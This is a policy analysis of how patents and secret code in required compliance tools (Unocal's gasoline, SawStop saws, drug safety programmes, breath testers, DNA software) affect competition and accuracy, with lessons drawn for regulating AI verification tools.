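A better arrangement would set the price in advance, as the main H.264 patent pool did. Its members announced their royalties in November 2003, before most companies had adopted the format and while several alternatives were still available. Many companies had been waiting to see the price before committing. The first 100,000 units were free, and larger sellers paid 10 to 20 cents a unit, up to an annual cap. By the time of the Microsoft trial, more than 1,100 companies had taken a licence.

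A patent pool for AI verification tools could make each auditor's first few audits of the year free and charge a published fee for the rest. The fee would have to be the same for the patent owners' competitors as for everyone else. This would be only a partial solution, because joining a pool is voluntary. Motorola stayed out of the H.264 pool, and a similar pool for Wi-Fi attracted few owners and few users.

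Unlike the judges in these cases, regulators can act before the test becomes compulsory. ISO already leaves a patent out of a standard if the owner won't promise to license it. A regulator should do the same, and should also ask the owner for the actual price.

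## Regulators that required a product only one firm could supply

When American regulators have come close to giving one company control over how everyone else complies, they have usually done so by accident, writing a technical requirement and learning late in the process that one company owned the practical way to meet it. The most expensive case involved gasoline in California, where the FTC put the cost at more than $500 million a year. Congress wrote a remedy for this problem into the Clean Air Act in 1970, but no agency appears to have used it.

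The gasoline and table saw cases are useful for AI law because they show how an owner behaves once companies need its permission to comply, and what a regulator can do about it afterwards. They are not evidence about whether a private test gives accurate results, since neither product is a verification tool.

### Unocal and California's clean gasoline

Between 1990 and 1994, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) wrote rules for a cleaner gasoline that refiners would have to sell for up to eight months of the year. The rules specified the fuel's composition and didn't name a supplier. Unocal, a California oil company, gave CARB the results of its research on how a fuel's properties affect exhaust emissions. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2005), Unocal was applying for a patent on this research when it told CARB that the research was "nonproprietary".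 Unocal also praised the flexibility of letting refiners sell any blend that a mathematical model predicted would be equally clean, but didn't mention that its patent would make that flexibility expensive.

Unocal announced its patent rights in January 1995, shortly before the rules were due to take effect and after refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon for major refiners that together had about 90% of the state's capacity to make the fuel. Unocal offered licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents to refiners that stayed out of court. A refiner that fought the patent and lost could therefore owe almost five times as much as one that signed early, which would discourage most small companies from challenging a patent's validity.

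The estimate of $500 million a year came from the FTC, which was suing Unocal, but Unocal's own economist testified that consumers would bear 90% of any royalty through higher gasoline prices.

The FTC filed its complaint in March 2003. An administrative judge dismissed it that November, the Commission revived it in 2004, and a trial ended in January 2005. Before a ruling, Chevron agreed to buy Unocal for about $18 billion and needed the FTC to clear the deal. In June 2005, the companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop their lawsuits and release the patents to the public. Unocal did not admit to breaking the law. Drivers who had already paid the higher prices brought class actions, which ended in a $48 million settlement, according to *CARB Compliant Gasoline Cases II*, an account by the law firm Tycko & Zavareei. The settlement equals about five weeks of the cost the FTC had estimated.

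California was lucky that Chevron wanted to buy Unocal, because Unocal might well have kept its royalties if it had gone on fighting the FTC. The FTC had alleged that if Unocal had been honest, CARB would have written different rules, or the licence terms would have been better, or both. An appeals court rejected much the same argument in the Rambus case three years later.

### SawStop and the table-saw proposal

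In 2017, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed requiring table saws to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a stand-in for a finger that approaches the blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could choose how to meet this limit, but Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017) pointed out that the rule would probably benefit SawStop, whose saws sense contact with skin electrically and brake the blade. The only competing saw was Bosch's REAXX, and SawStop had recently won a ruling that the REAXX infringed a SawStop patent.

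Steve Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, started working on the idea in 1999. Gass spent years offering licences to saw manufacturers but never reached a deal, according to *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic*. In 2003, he and his partners asked the CPSC to make such technology compulsory, and SawStop released its own saw a year later.

The rule never took effect, so no manufacturer paid a royalty because of it. The larger cost was probably the delay. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* cites staff estimates that the technology could prevent or lessen 70–90% of blade injuries and that a rule would bring net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. If the lower figure is right, a decade without the rule loses more than $6 billion in net benefits.

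Patents were not the only reason for the delay, but the commission dealt with them very late. The CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2017) record a proposal to mention the American National Standards Institute's patent policy, so the commissioners knew about the issue by then. In October 2023, the CPSC voted 3–1 to publish a revised proposal (CPSC, 2023). That December, 20 years after the commission received SawStop's petition, Feldman's *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule* (2023) supported more time for comments, partly because information about intellectual property had "only recently" entered the record.

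In February 2024, SawStop promised to dedicate one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). The company noted that opponents had called this patent their main obstacle to making safer saws. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of SawStop's other patents had already expired.

The offer was generous, but a competitor that built prototypes before the effective date would still have risked a lawsuit. SawStop would have had saws in the shops on the first day, when its competitors might have had only drawings. It would have been better to release the patent when the commission adopted the rule, so that competitors had the whole transition period to design their saws.

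The CPSC withdrew the proposal in August 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reports that Feldman, by then acting chairman, called the withdrawal of this and several other proposals a return to "sound science and common sense", and that consumer advocates predicted more amputations. Altendorf and Felder had already found ways around SawStop's patents, often using cameras and AI to spot a hand near the blade. Their best-known examples are sliding-table saws, mostly large workshop machines, so it isn't clear that a cheap saw could use the same technology.

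A company that sells an AI test has the same reason to lobby for a rule that only its product satisfies. The test could still be good, just as Gass's saw does protect fingers, but a regulator that receives such a petition should ask the company about its patents.

### Patented safety programmes for dangerous drugs

The drug cases most resemble AI auditing because the patented product was itself a system for checking compliance. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs only if the manufacturer runs a safety programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. A programme may restrict which doctors can prescribe the drug or which pharmacies can dispense it.

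Until December 2019, a company that wanted to sell a generic version of such a drug generally had to share a single safety system with the brand-name manufacturer, so it needed the cooperation of a company that stood to lose sales to it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* reports testimony from a senior FDA official that some brand-name companies prolonged negotiations over shared systems and refused to sell the samples that generic manufacturers needed for testing.

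However, the old version of section 355-1, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, let the FDA allow a generic manufacturer to use a separate system if the burden of creating a shared one outweighed the benefit. The FDA could also do so if a patent or trade secret covered part of the system and the generic manufacturer certified that it had tried and failed to get a licence. The FDA could also try to negotiate a licence itself.

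The FDA rarely granted these waivers. Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Explains Why it Waived a Shared REMS for Letairis Generics* that a waiver that year was the fourth in the agency's history. That total covers both grounds, so the patent clause may have helped even fewer companies.

Congress then changed the default so that a generic manufacturer may use a different system without first trying and failing to get a licence, provided the system "achieves the same level of safety". The FDA can also require that the new system be open to other generic versions of the same drug, so that its first user can't shut them out. But the agency may still insist on one shared system if it decides that no separate system would be good enough. In that case, a company that can't get a licence no longer has an express exception, because the amendment removed the old patent clause.

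*Jazz v. Avadel* shows how a patent on a safety system can outlast the requirement that made it valuable. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug whose active ingredient, GHB, is known as a date-rape drug. The FDA originally required Jazz to distribute Xyrem through a single pharmacy. Jazz held a patent on a computer system for managing this distribution, which tracked prescriptions, patients and doctors in one database. The system also identified patients who paid cash, because this was a possible sign of abuse.

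Jazz listed the patent in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of drug patents, in 2014. The owner of a listed patent can sue a competitor and trigger a presumptive 30-month suspension of the competitor's approval. The FDA doesn't check whether a patent belongs in the register. The agency dropped the single-pharmacy requirement for Xyrem in 2017, but the patent stayed listed.

In December 2020, Avadel applied to sell a version that patients take once a night instead of twice. Avadel's safety programme used several pharmacies and databases, but the FDA still made the company respond to Jazz's patent, and Jazz sued.

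Avadel won in February 2023. In *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Avadel CNS Pharmaceuticals, LLC*, Judge Lourie (2023) wrote for the Federal Circuit that only patents on a drug or a method of using it can be listed in the register, and that Jazz's patent covered neither because it described a system of computer memories and a data processor. The court ordered Jazz to ask the FDA to remove the listing. By then the patent had expired, and the extra protection that came with it had only about four months left.

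The court did not decide whether companies may generally enforce patents on safety programmes. Another part of the statute forbids companies to use the programmes to "block or delay" a competitor's approval, and Avadel argued that Jazz's listing did this. The judges didn't need to rule on that argument, so the next generic manufacturer may have to make it again.

A state agency that publishes a list of approved AI tests could easily make the FDA's mistake. If it accepted sellers' descriptions of their patents without checking them, and never removed tests it no longer needed, an auditor with a different method might still have to deal with an old patent.

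### A compulsory licence that nobody has ordered

Section 308 of the Clean Air Act lets a federal court order a patent owner to license technology that a company needs to meet certain air pollution rules. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Mandatory licensing* (2018), covers standards for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants and new vehicles. The owner gets paid on terms the court considers reasonable.

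To get such a licence under the eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), a company must first make a reasonable effort to get one from the patent's owner. If that fails, it can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with a copy of the patent and a complete draft licence. The EPA must find, among other things, that the company can't reasonably comply in any other way and that withholding the patent may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. The agency then applies to the Attorney General, who decides whether to go to court. Each application can cover only one patent, so a company that needs several must repeat the process for each.

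*Public Patent Powers* (2025), a survey in the Michigan Law Review, finds that neither the EPA nor the Justice Department has ever requested such a licence. The survey covers 68 federal laws that give officials some control over patents. Officials regularly use some of these powers, such as the government's right to use a patent itself and pay afterwards, but they appear never to have ordered a compulsory licence in peacetime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has refused every request for a compulsory licence on drugs and other medical inventions developed with federal money.

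There is only weak evidence for the claim, made by defenders of such laws, that the threat of a compulsory license alone can make owners more reasonable. *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection* (1993), a law journal comment, describes a 1982 American Bar Association survey in which section 308 had no effect on companies' decisions about whether to license a finished product. By then, the EPA had gone 12 years without using the section, so companies may have had little reason to fear it.

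The comment also gives an example of the EPA avoiding the issue. In 1992, when considering how to limit dry cleaners' emissions of a toxic solvent, the agency decided that one type of control was "unachievable" for some existing machines because the device was patented. The comment argues that the EPA should ignore patents when it sets such limits, since it can get a licence for anyone who needs one. That is right in principle, but it assumes that the EPA would complete a slow and untested procedure. A dry cleaner facing a deadline would be taking a considerable risk by relying on that.

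Judges have sometimes protected the public more directly, by refusing to stop an infringer. In 1934 a federal appeals court found that Milwaukee's sewage works used a patented process without permission, but wouldn't order the works to stop, because the city would have had to discharge raw sewage into Lake Michigan. In 1979 the U.S. International Trade Commission let carmakers keep importing infringing machines that they needed to build more efficient engines. The commission has refused to block infringing imports to protect the public only three times.

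A federal AI law could include its own version of section 308 with fewer stages and a deadline for each. Illinois and California probably couldn't do this, because patents are federal rights, so they would need to secure licence terms before requiring a patented test.

### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers have moved some of them to China through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit controlled chips with a way of verifying their location. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department six months to impose the requirement and did not specify a technique.

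The technique that researchers discuss most relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. A signal travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets the reply 10 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because congestion can also delay a message.

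The chip's manufacturer would probably own the most important part of such a system, because it controls the chip's keys and internal software. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software customers could choose to install. No independent firm could build a full replacement without Nvidia's cooperation, even under a rule that never mentioned Nvidia.

That would give the manufacturer a conflict of interest, since it would be reporting on chips it had sold. A government could reduce the problem by running the timing servers itself, or paying someone independent to do it, and requiring the manufacturer only to supply chips that can sign a reply. The manufacturer would keep its keys secret, but others would measure and interpret the delay.

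### What a supplier can charge when leaving is expensive

A supplier can overcharge a customer without holding a patent if switching to a rival is expensive. Suppose an audit firm runs all its tests on one company's platform, and a rival platform of equal quality costs $120,000 a year. Switching would involve a one-time cost of $300,000 to retrain staff, convert records and rerun old tests so that clients could compare this year's scores with last year's.

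Over three years, the rival would cost $360,000 in fees plus $300,000 for the switch, a total of $660,000, or $220,000 a year. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $100,000 a year more than its rival before the firm would save money by leaving.

The ceiling is the rival's price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years the firm expects to use the new tool. It is $180,000 if the firm expects to use the tool for five years and $420,000 if it expects to use it for only one. Frequent rule changes could therefore help the current supplier, because an auditor who isn't sure that a new tool will still be acceptable next year has little reason to pay to switch.

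A regulator can lower the supplier's maximum price without imposing price controls. If every platform had to export its results in a common format, and that cut the switching cost to $60,000, the supplier could charge at most $140,000 a year over three years.

If a rule names the current supplier's platform, the rival's price no longer limits what the supplier can charge, because the rival's product doesn't satisfy the law. If the audit firm earns $600,000 a year from required audits after paying its other costs, it would be better off paying $590,000 for the platform than giving up the work. The supplier might charge less to avoid complaints from regulators and clients. But that restraint would come from political pressure rather than competition, and a new owner might care less about such pressure, particularly if the new owner were an AI developer.

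### Would the tool exist without a patent?

The best argument for private ownership is that it gives firms a reason to invent the tool. Suppose a firm could spend $3 million developing a new jailbreak test and checking that its scores predict real failures, and that each audit would then cost $10,000 to run. If competitors could copy the method at once, they would push the price down towards $10,000, and the firm would never recover its investment. A firm that foresaw this wouldn't develop the test. With a patent, it could charge $40,000 per audit and recover the $3 million after 100 audits. Auditors would also gain if the next-best method cost them $80,000.

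SawStop is the strongest example. The established manufacturers had the money and the factories, but an outsider, Stephen Gass, developed the saw, and they wouldn't license it from him. Without patents, they could have waited for him to prove that the saw would sell and then copied it. Anyone who wants to abolish patents on required products has to explain why someone like Gass would still take the risk.

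The argument is much weaker for Jazz. The FDA wouldn't let the company sell Xyrem without a safety programme, so Jazz had to build one whether or not it could get a patent. Similarly, a developer that is legally required to test its models has a reason to create tests even if it can't charge other companies for them.

Even in SawStop's case, the argument supports only the price that an invention could have sold for before the rule, since the prospect of that price already gave inventors an incentive without any hold-up. A rule also brings the inventor more customers, so a lower price per unit may be enough to cover the cost of the research.

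The 1982 survey provides a little evidence on whether weaker patent rights discourage invention. About 16% of the companies that knew about section 308 took it into account when deciding whether to invest in an idea for pollution control. That suggests the section had some effect, even though the EPA never used the power it granted. But some of those companies may have considered the law and invested anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many inventions were lost.

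The market for AI audits may be too small for a patent to provide enough incentive. If ten developers each need one audit a year, the firm in the example would take ten years to get its $3 million back, and by then its test would almost certainly be obsolete. To recover the money in two years, it would have to charge $160,000 per audit, twice the cost of the next-best method, and nobody would pay that unless the law made them. In a market this small, the government will probably have to pay for some of the development.

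An agency could commission the test itself, paying the $3 million, publishing the method and letting every auditor use it. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the test turned out to be useless, whereas a private inventor risks its own money, and officials might pick the wrong contractor. But the agency could ask for the test it most needed instead of waiting for someone to find it profitable.

The contract would have to deal with patents explicitly. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, which sets the default rules for inventions made with federal money, the contractor can usually keep the patent. The government gets a free licence for itself and those working on its behalf, but an auditor hired by a developer isn't working for the government. Taxpayers could therefore fund a required test that auditors still have to pay to use.

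Companies may object that such conditions will drive them away. From 1989 to 1995, the NIH used a clause that required reasonable prices for some drugs developed with its help, and it dropped the clause after hearing this objection. *Public Patent Powers* cites later research that found about as many research agreements a year while the clause was in use as before it. The NIH applied the clause inconsistently, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it casts doubt on the objection.

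A government can also buy a patent after the invention exists, which lets officials see whether it works before they pay. American agencies have bought patents for defence, though not for decades. Agreeing on a price is difficult, but the government can bargain much better before it adopts a rule that requires the invention. If CARB had known about Unocal's application and bought the rights for $100 million, California would have recovered the money in less than three months, going by the FTC's estimate.

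Prizes work well if the government can describe what it wants but doesn't know who can make it. Georgetown Law's *The Impacts of Patents on Innovative Environmental Technology* mentions a proposal to base prizes on an inventor's development costs and research risks. For AI, the organiser would need a way to recognise a good test. It could take 100 sound models, secretly plant flaws in 50 of them, and award the prize to the first team whose method found at least 45 of the flawed models and wrongly flagged no more than two of the others. This would work for known kinds of flaw, but it wouldn't show whether the method could find dangers nobody had thought of.

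Commissioning seems the best choice for a test that only a few developers need. Patents make more sense for a product like a table saw, which has many buyers outside the regulated market or before the rule exists, as long as the regulator agrees on licence terms in advance.

### Naming a product or setting a performance level

Regulators can have legitimate reasons to name a product in a rule. Every company gets the same test, so the public can compare the results, and an inspector needs to check only whether the company used that test. The regulator also doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is just as good. When the FDA limited Xyrem to one pharmacy, every patient's records went into one database, where a pharmacist could notice someone getting prescriptions for the drug from several doctors.

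A performance rule gives up some of this simplicity so that competitors can enter. The 2019 change to the drug law, for example, lets a company use different methods if the FDA decides that they achieve the same level of safety. Making that comparison requires expertise that the FDA has but a new state AI office may lack.

SawStop's history shows that a performance rule can favour one supplier. The CPSC's limit didn't name a supplier, and the test required little more than a hot dog, but in 2017 a manufacturer would have struggled to pass it without risking a patent suit. Before adopting a performance level, a regulator should find out how many independent companies can meet it and lawfully sell their products. If only one can, the regulator should treat the rule as if it named that company's product and settle the licence terms before adopting it.

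Performance rules are harder to write for AI verification tools than for saws, because the tool is itself a test and the rule has to specify how good a test must be. The trial with planted flaws could be used for this as well as for a prize. The regulator would approve any tool that reached the required score, and a new company could apply at any time. The regulator would have to own the flawed models and keep them secret, because a seller could otherwise tune its tool to find only those flaws.

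If no such trial is ready and a regulator has to name a product, it can still leave room for competitors. European procurement law generally requires a public buyer that names a brand to add "or equivalent", and an AI rule could include the same words. The rule could also end the product's approval on a set date unless the regulator renews it. The supplier would then know that a competitor might replace it, and users would have a reason to keep their records in a form they could move to another product.

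## Secret forensic software and what inspection of it found

New Jersey's Attorney General chose one company's breath tester for drink-driving cases, much as an AI regulator might choose one company's verification tool. By 2008, police in all but four counties were using it. The manufacturer, Draeger, wouldn't let defendants see the code. Companies that sell DNA analysis software have often refused too, and most judges have let them. The few inspections that courts ordered found one fault in the breath tester that could change a result, one undisclosed function in New York City's DNA software, and a lot of untidy code.

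### The breath tester in New Jersey

Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester, in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008. In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is guilty without any other proof of drunkenness, so the machine's reading can decide the case.

The court first sent the dispute to a retired judge, Michael Patrick King. Draeger turned down his invitation to join the case and kept its code secret, so he had to rely on black-box testing, in which technicians give the machine samples of known alcohol content and check its readings. After four months of testimony, he found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court ordered a review of the code. The court wanted one independent software firm to do the review, but the two sides couldn't agree on a firm and King felt unqualified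 to pick one, so each side hired its own. The two firms disagreed in their reports, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

The defence's expert reported thousands of errors, which Linux Today covered under the headline *Secret Breathalyzer Source Code Has 19400 Errors*. A defence lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess* said that the firm Draeger hired also thought the code was badly written. The judges decided that most of the complaints were about style, and they concentrated on four issues.

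Two of these concerned calculations that the defence believed inflated the results. One compensated for an ageing fuel cell by raising its reading by up to a quarter of the difference between the machine's two sensor readings. The other gave more weight to air from the end of a breath, which comes from deeper in the lungs. The court found both scientifically sound. The third complaint was that someone had disabled a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts mostly agreed that the machine would freeze after such an error, and the court saw no credible evidence that it would print a wrong result.

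The fourth issue, a buffer overflow, could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest measures each breath with both sensors and reports the lowest acceptable reading. If the first two breaths differ too much, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had left room for only four, so the program overwrote the fuel cell's reading of the second breath. If that was the lowest acceptable reading, the machine reported the next one up. The machine drops the third decimal place, so a driver whose correct figure was 0.079 (reported as 0.07) might get 0.081 (reported as 0.08) and be over the limit.

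Draeger's own expert found the overflow during the review that the company had resisted. Both sides' outside reviewers had the code but missed the fuel-cell adjustment, a step that changed readings. It became known only when Draeger's programmer described it. An inspection that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The court let prosecutions resume on conditions. Draeger had to fix the overflow, and the state had to get the error detection switched back on and recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year. Prosecutors had to recalculate every pending result that involved three breaths, which they could do because the machine had printed all six readings correctly. Nobody could recalculate a result from an AI testing tool that kept only the final score. The court also required each report to show the software version, and the state to give specific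 public notice of any later change to the code. Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers at a reasonable price.

Other problems with the Alcotest were unrelated to its secret code. The state had doubled the difference allowed between two breath readings in a valid test, and King criticised this before anyone outside Draeger had seen the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the wider range, and results that relied on it could no longer prove the offence by themselves. Ten years later the court dealt with a calibration failure that reading the code would not have revealed. The state had accused a police sergeant of skipping a temperature check, and the failure cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests.

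### Access to TrueAllele's code

When several people have handled a gun, an analyst often can't separate their DNA by eye, so laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did instead.

One such program, TrueAllele, belongs to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that it had been used in more than 850 criminal cases, and that the government laboratories using it couldn't see its source code.

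Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code after prosecutors in Jersey City charged him with a murder in 2017. Conventional methods couldn't interpret the DNA on the guns, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it.

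Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code while under video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes. The expert would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of confidentiality. Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who advised the defence, objected that he wouldn't be able to run the program. Perlin's estimate supports his objection, since nobody can check 170,000 lines just by reading them in a supervised room.

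The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) gave the defence access to the software's code and to development records such as bug reports and change logs. The access came under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant must show a particular need for such access. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including what the defence's expert says; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case.

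Eighteen courts had already refused defendants access to the same code. The New Jersey judges weren't persuaded by the number and called those rulings a "house of cards", because many of them traced back to a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that rested on Perlin's testimony and two studies he had co-written.

### The undisclosed function in New York's software

The best evidence for the *Pickett* ruling came from New York. The DNA laboratory at the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and refused for years to let defence experts examine it. In 2016 Valerie Caproni became the first federal judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the defendant, Kevin Johnson, was charged over two guns. FST had produced a likelihood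 ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

Adams also reviewed the code in that case, as part of a defence team that found an undisclosed function. FST was supposed to compare DNA at 15 places in the genome. At each place, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's variants in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, the function deleted that place from the calculation without telling the user. This could remove evidence that pointed away from a suspect.

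*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar et al., 2019) traces the function to the weeks after the laboratory started using FST in April 2011. The office took the program offline almost at once, changed it and brought it back in June. It had already validated FST and obtained approval from the state's forensic science commission, and it didn't tell the commission about the change. An official later said that telling the commission wasn't necessary because the method was the same.

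Caproni's protective order barred the defence team from discussing what it had found. She lifted the order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code. That allowed Matthews and colleagues, who include Adams and two defence lawyers, to run FST with the function switched on and off. The function deleted data from 104 of the laboratory's own 439 validation samples.

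The effect on results was much smaller. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who hadn't contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. Their tables show 23 comparisons that wrongly pointed towards someone with the function on, and also 23 with it off. Turning it on made the results wrongly point towards four or five more people and stopped them from doing so for about as many others. Matthews and colleagues still conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, and it did make several false matches look stronger. *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, a study co-written by developers of a rival program, found that deleting a place helped the defendant on average if the sample showed six variants there and hurt the defendant if it showed five.

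The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 investigations. If those resembled the validation samples, the function deleted data in roughly 320 of them and changed the direction of the result in very few. The failure to disclose the function was still serious, because the laboratory had given courts and the commission an incorrect description of how FST worked, and defendants could not find out whether the function had changed the result in their case.

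### STRmix and its fifteen coding faults

STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, has a more open record. Its *Summary of miscodes* lists fifteen faults that had affected likelihood ratios by May 2024 and gives the versions involved and the likely effect of each.

The best known fault appeared in Queensland, Australia. The state's laboratory noticed it in December 2014, and STRmix (2016) says that it issued a correction within a week. The fault could make a ratio about ten times too high or too low, but only for mixtures from three or four people. Newspaper reports and several briefs in *Pickett* said it had produced wrong results in 60 cases. STRmix (2021), a reply to those briefs, says the fault affected only some of the 60. The laboratory reissued 24 statements, all before the cases came to court. Some gave the same figure as before, because Australian laboratories don't report ratios above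 100 billion. A search of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 more instances, or about one in 900.

These figures come from the company, which has an interest in playing down the faults. But they do correct the *Pickett* opinion, which says near the beginning that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after a court forced it to reveal its code. Much later, the opinion says that testing found the errors first.

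Another fault matters to anyone who approves software once and then relies on it. STRmix's programmers fixed a problem with very large numbers in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making later versions more efficient. In rare cases, the fault could have excluded someone whose DNA was in the sample.

### Do validation studies make inspection unnecessary?

Companies that keep their code secret argue that software should be judged by whether its answers are right, which validation studies test directly. The argument is strong for a breath tester, because a technician can test it on a solution with a known amount of alcohol. If the machine keeps measuring the solution correctly, its inner workings matter less.

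DNA software is harder to check in this way because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a mixture. A study can show that the program usually favours including people who contributed DNA and excluding people who didn't, but not that a ratio of 66 million should have been 66 million rather than 60,000. Scores on many AI safety tests have the same weakness, because a model's true level of danger is seldom known.

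Validation also covers only the version and situations tested. The medical examiner's office validated FST before adding the function. Testing the Alcotest with known samples doesn't trigger its overflow unless the test includes a third breath, and STRmix's developers admit they hadn't specifically tested the circumstances that led to the Queensland fault. One of the groups that filed briefs in *Pickett* pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

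Those studies weren't very independent either. Seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the other.

NIST's *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review of the scientific basis for these methods, is a more neutral source. ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods* quotes the 2021 draft as finding "not enough publicly available data" for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods are, including the software. NIST published the final version in December 2024, after considering 63 sets of comments and several newer studies. The draft's finding weakens the companies' case because it means outsiders can't check the evidence they are told to rely on. But it isn't evidence that the software gives wrong answers, and a company could largely meet the objection by publishing its test data without revealing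 any code.

STRmix's stronger argument is that code review finds little. By 2021 the company knew of 14 faults. Users or staff had noticed three through odd results and found the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps. Outside experts had inspected the code three times without finding any of them, although some were there at the time. Adams disputes part of this. A court in Washington State wrote that he had identified problems in STRmix's code that harmed its performance, but STRmix replies that the transcript shows him saying only that he had learned important things from it.

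Recalculation seems to be better at catching arithmetic errors, and inspection at catching undisclosed steps. FST's results gave no sign that the program had deleted anything, so a defence expert who had only the results would have had little reason to suspect it. This pattern comes from only three or four tools, but it suggests that an auditor of AI evaluation software should do both.

The companies' last objection is that disclosure helps competitors. Perlin testified that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that his code would be valuable to them. TrueAllele has a patent, but the patent documents don't include the code. The worry is a reasonable objection to publishing the code, but a much weaker one to a confidential review that excludes experts who work for competitors, as Pickett's lawyers proposed. Under a standing policy, defence experts who sign a confidentiality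 agreement can see STRmix's code, and STRmix was still TrueAllele's leading competitor when *Pickett* was decided in 2021.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Judges still side with Cybergenetics more often than not. On March 26, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed TrueAllele's reliability in *United States v. Anderson*, a precedent that Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* calls a model ruling. In February 2026, a trial court in Dodge County, Georgia, refused a defendant access to the code, according to a list of decisions kept by Cybergenetics. The company's *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than 50 rulings that admitted the software after a challenge and says that higher courts upheld it in all nine appeals.

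*Pickett* doesn't contradict that count, because it concerned access to the code, not TrueAllele's reliability. Federal courts in New Jersey must now follow *Anderson* on reliability, while a defendant in a New Jersey state court can cite *Pickett* to get the code before the court rules on reliability.

Cybergenetics has softened its position, at least in public. It says in a press release on Police1 that legal teams can run TrueAllele on their own case data and inspect the source code confidentially, subject to its policies. The terms of access matter a great deal, as Pickett's lawyers found. Representative Mark Takano has proposed a bill in Congress that would prevent trade secrecy from ever overriding a defendant's right to a fair trial, but it hasn't become law.

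### Four forms of access

Courts have tried or considered four ways of checking a secret tool.

| Form of access | Where | What it revealed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without the code | Alcotest, first hearings; STRmix users | Alcotest measured known samples correctly; users found five of STRmix's first 14 faults | Missed the Alcotest's overflow |
| Confidential review | Alcotest, FST, STRmix | The overflow and FST's undisclosed function; none of STRmix's known faults | Reviewers may be unable to warn others |
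| Expert appointed by the court | Alcotest, considered more than once | Nothing, because nobody made an appointment | Hard to agree on a person |
| Open publication | FST, from 2017 | How often the function deleted data, and how little it changed results | Competitors can read the code too |

New Jersey never managed to use an appointed expert, though that looks like the obvious compromise. *Alcotest Breath Machine*, a reprint of King's report, records that the Supreme Court told King in 2006 to designate an independent expert and that he decided it wasn't necessary. A later plan for a jointly chosen software firm also failed. An AI regulator that wants a neutral inspector should appoint one before any dispute begins, when neither side yet knows which of them the findings will hurt.

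Confidential review found the most important faults, but it can also keep them secret from the people they affect. Johnson's experts knew about FST's function in 2016, but for about a year the order in his case stopped them from telling other defendants whose cases depended on the same program. A better order would protect the code and let reviewers publish the faults. It would also let them run the program, since Matthews and colleagues could measure the function's effect only by switching it off.

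New Jersey's rules on version numbers and public notice impose little burden by comparison. If New York had required the same notice in 2011, the commission would have learned about the change to FST before the laboratory used it in most of those 1,350 investigations.

### Differences between a trial and an AI audit

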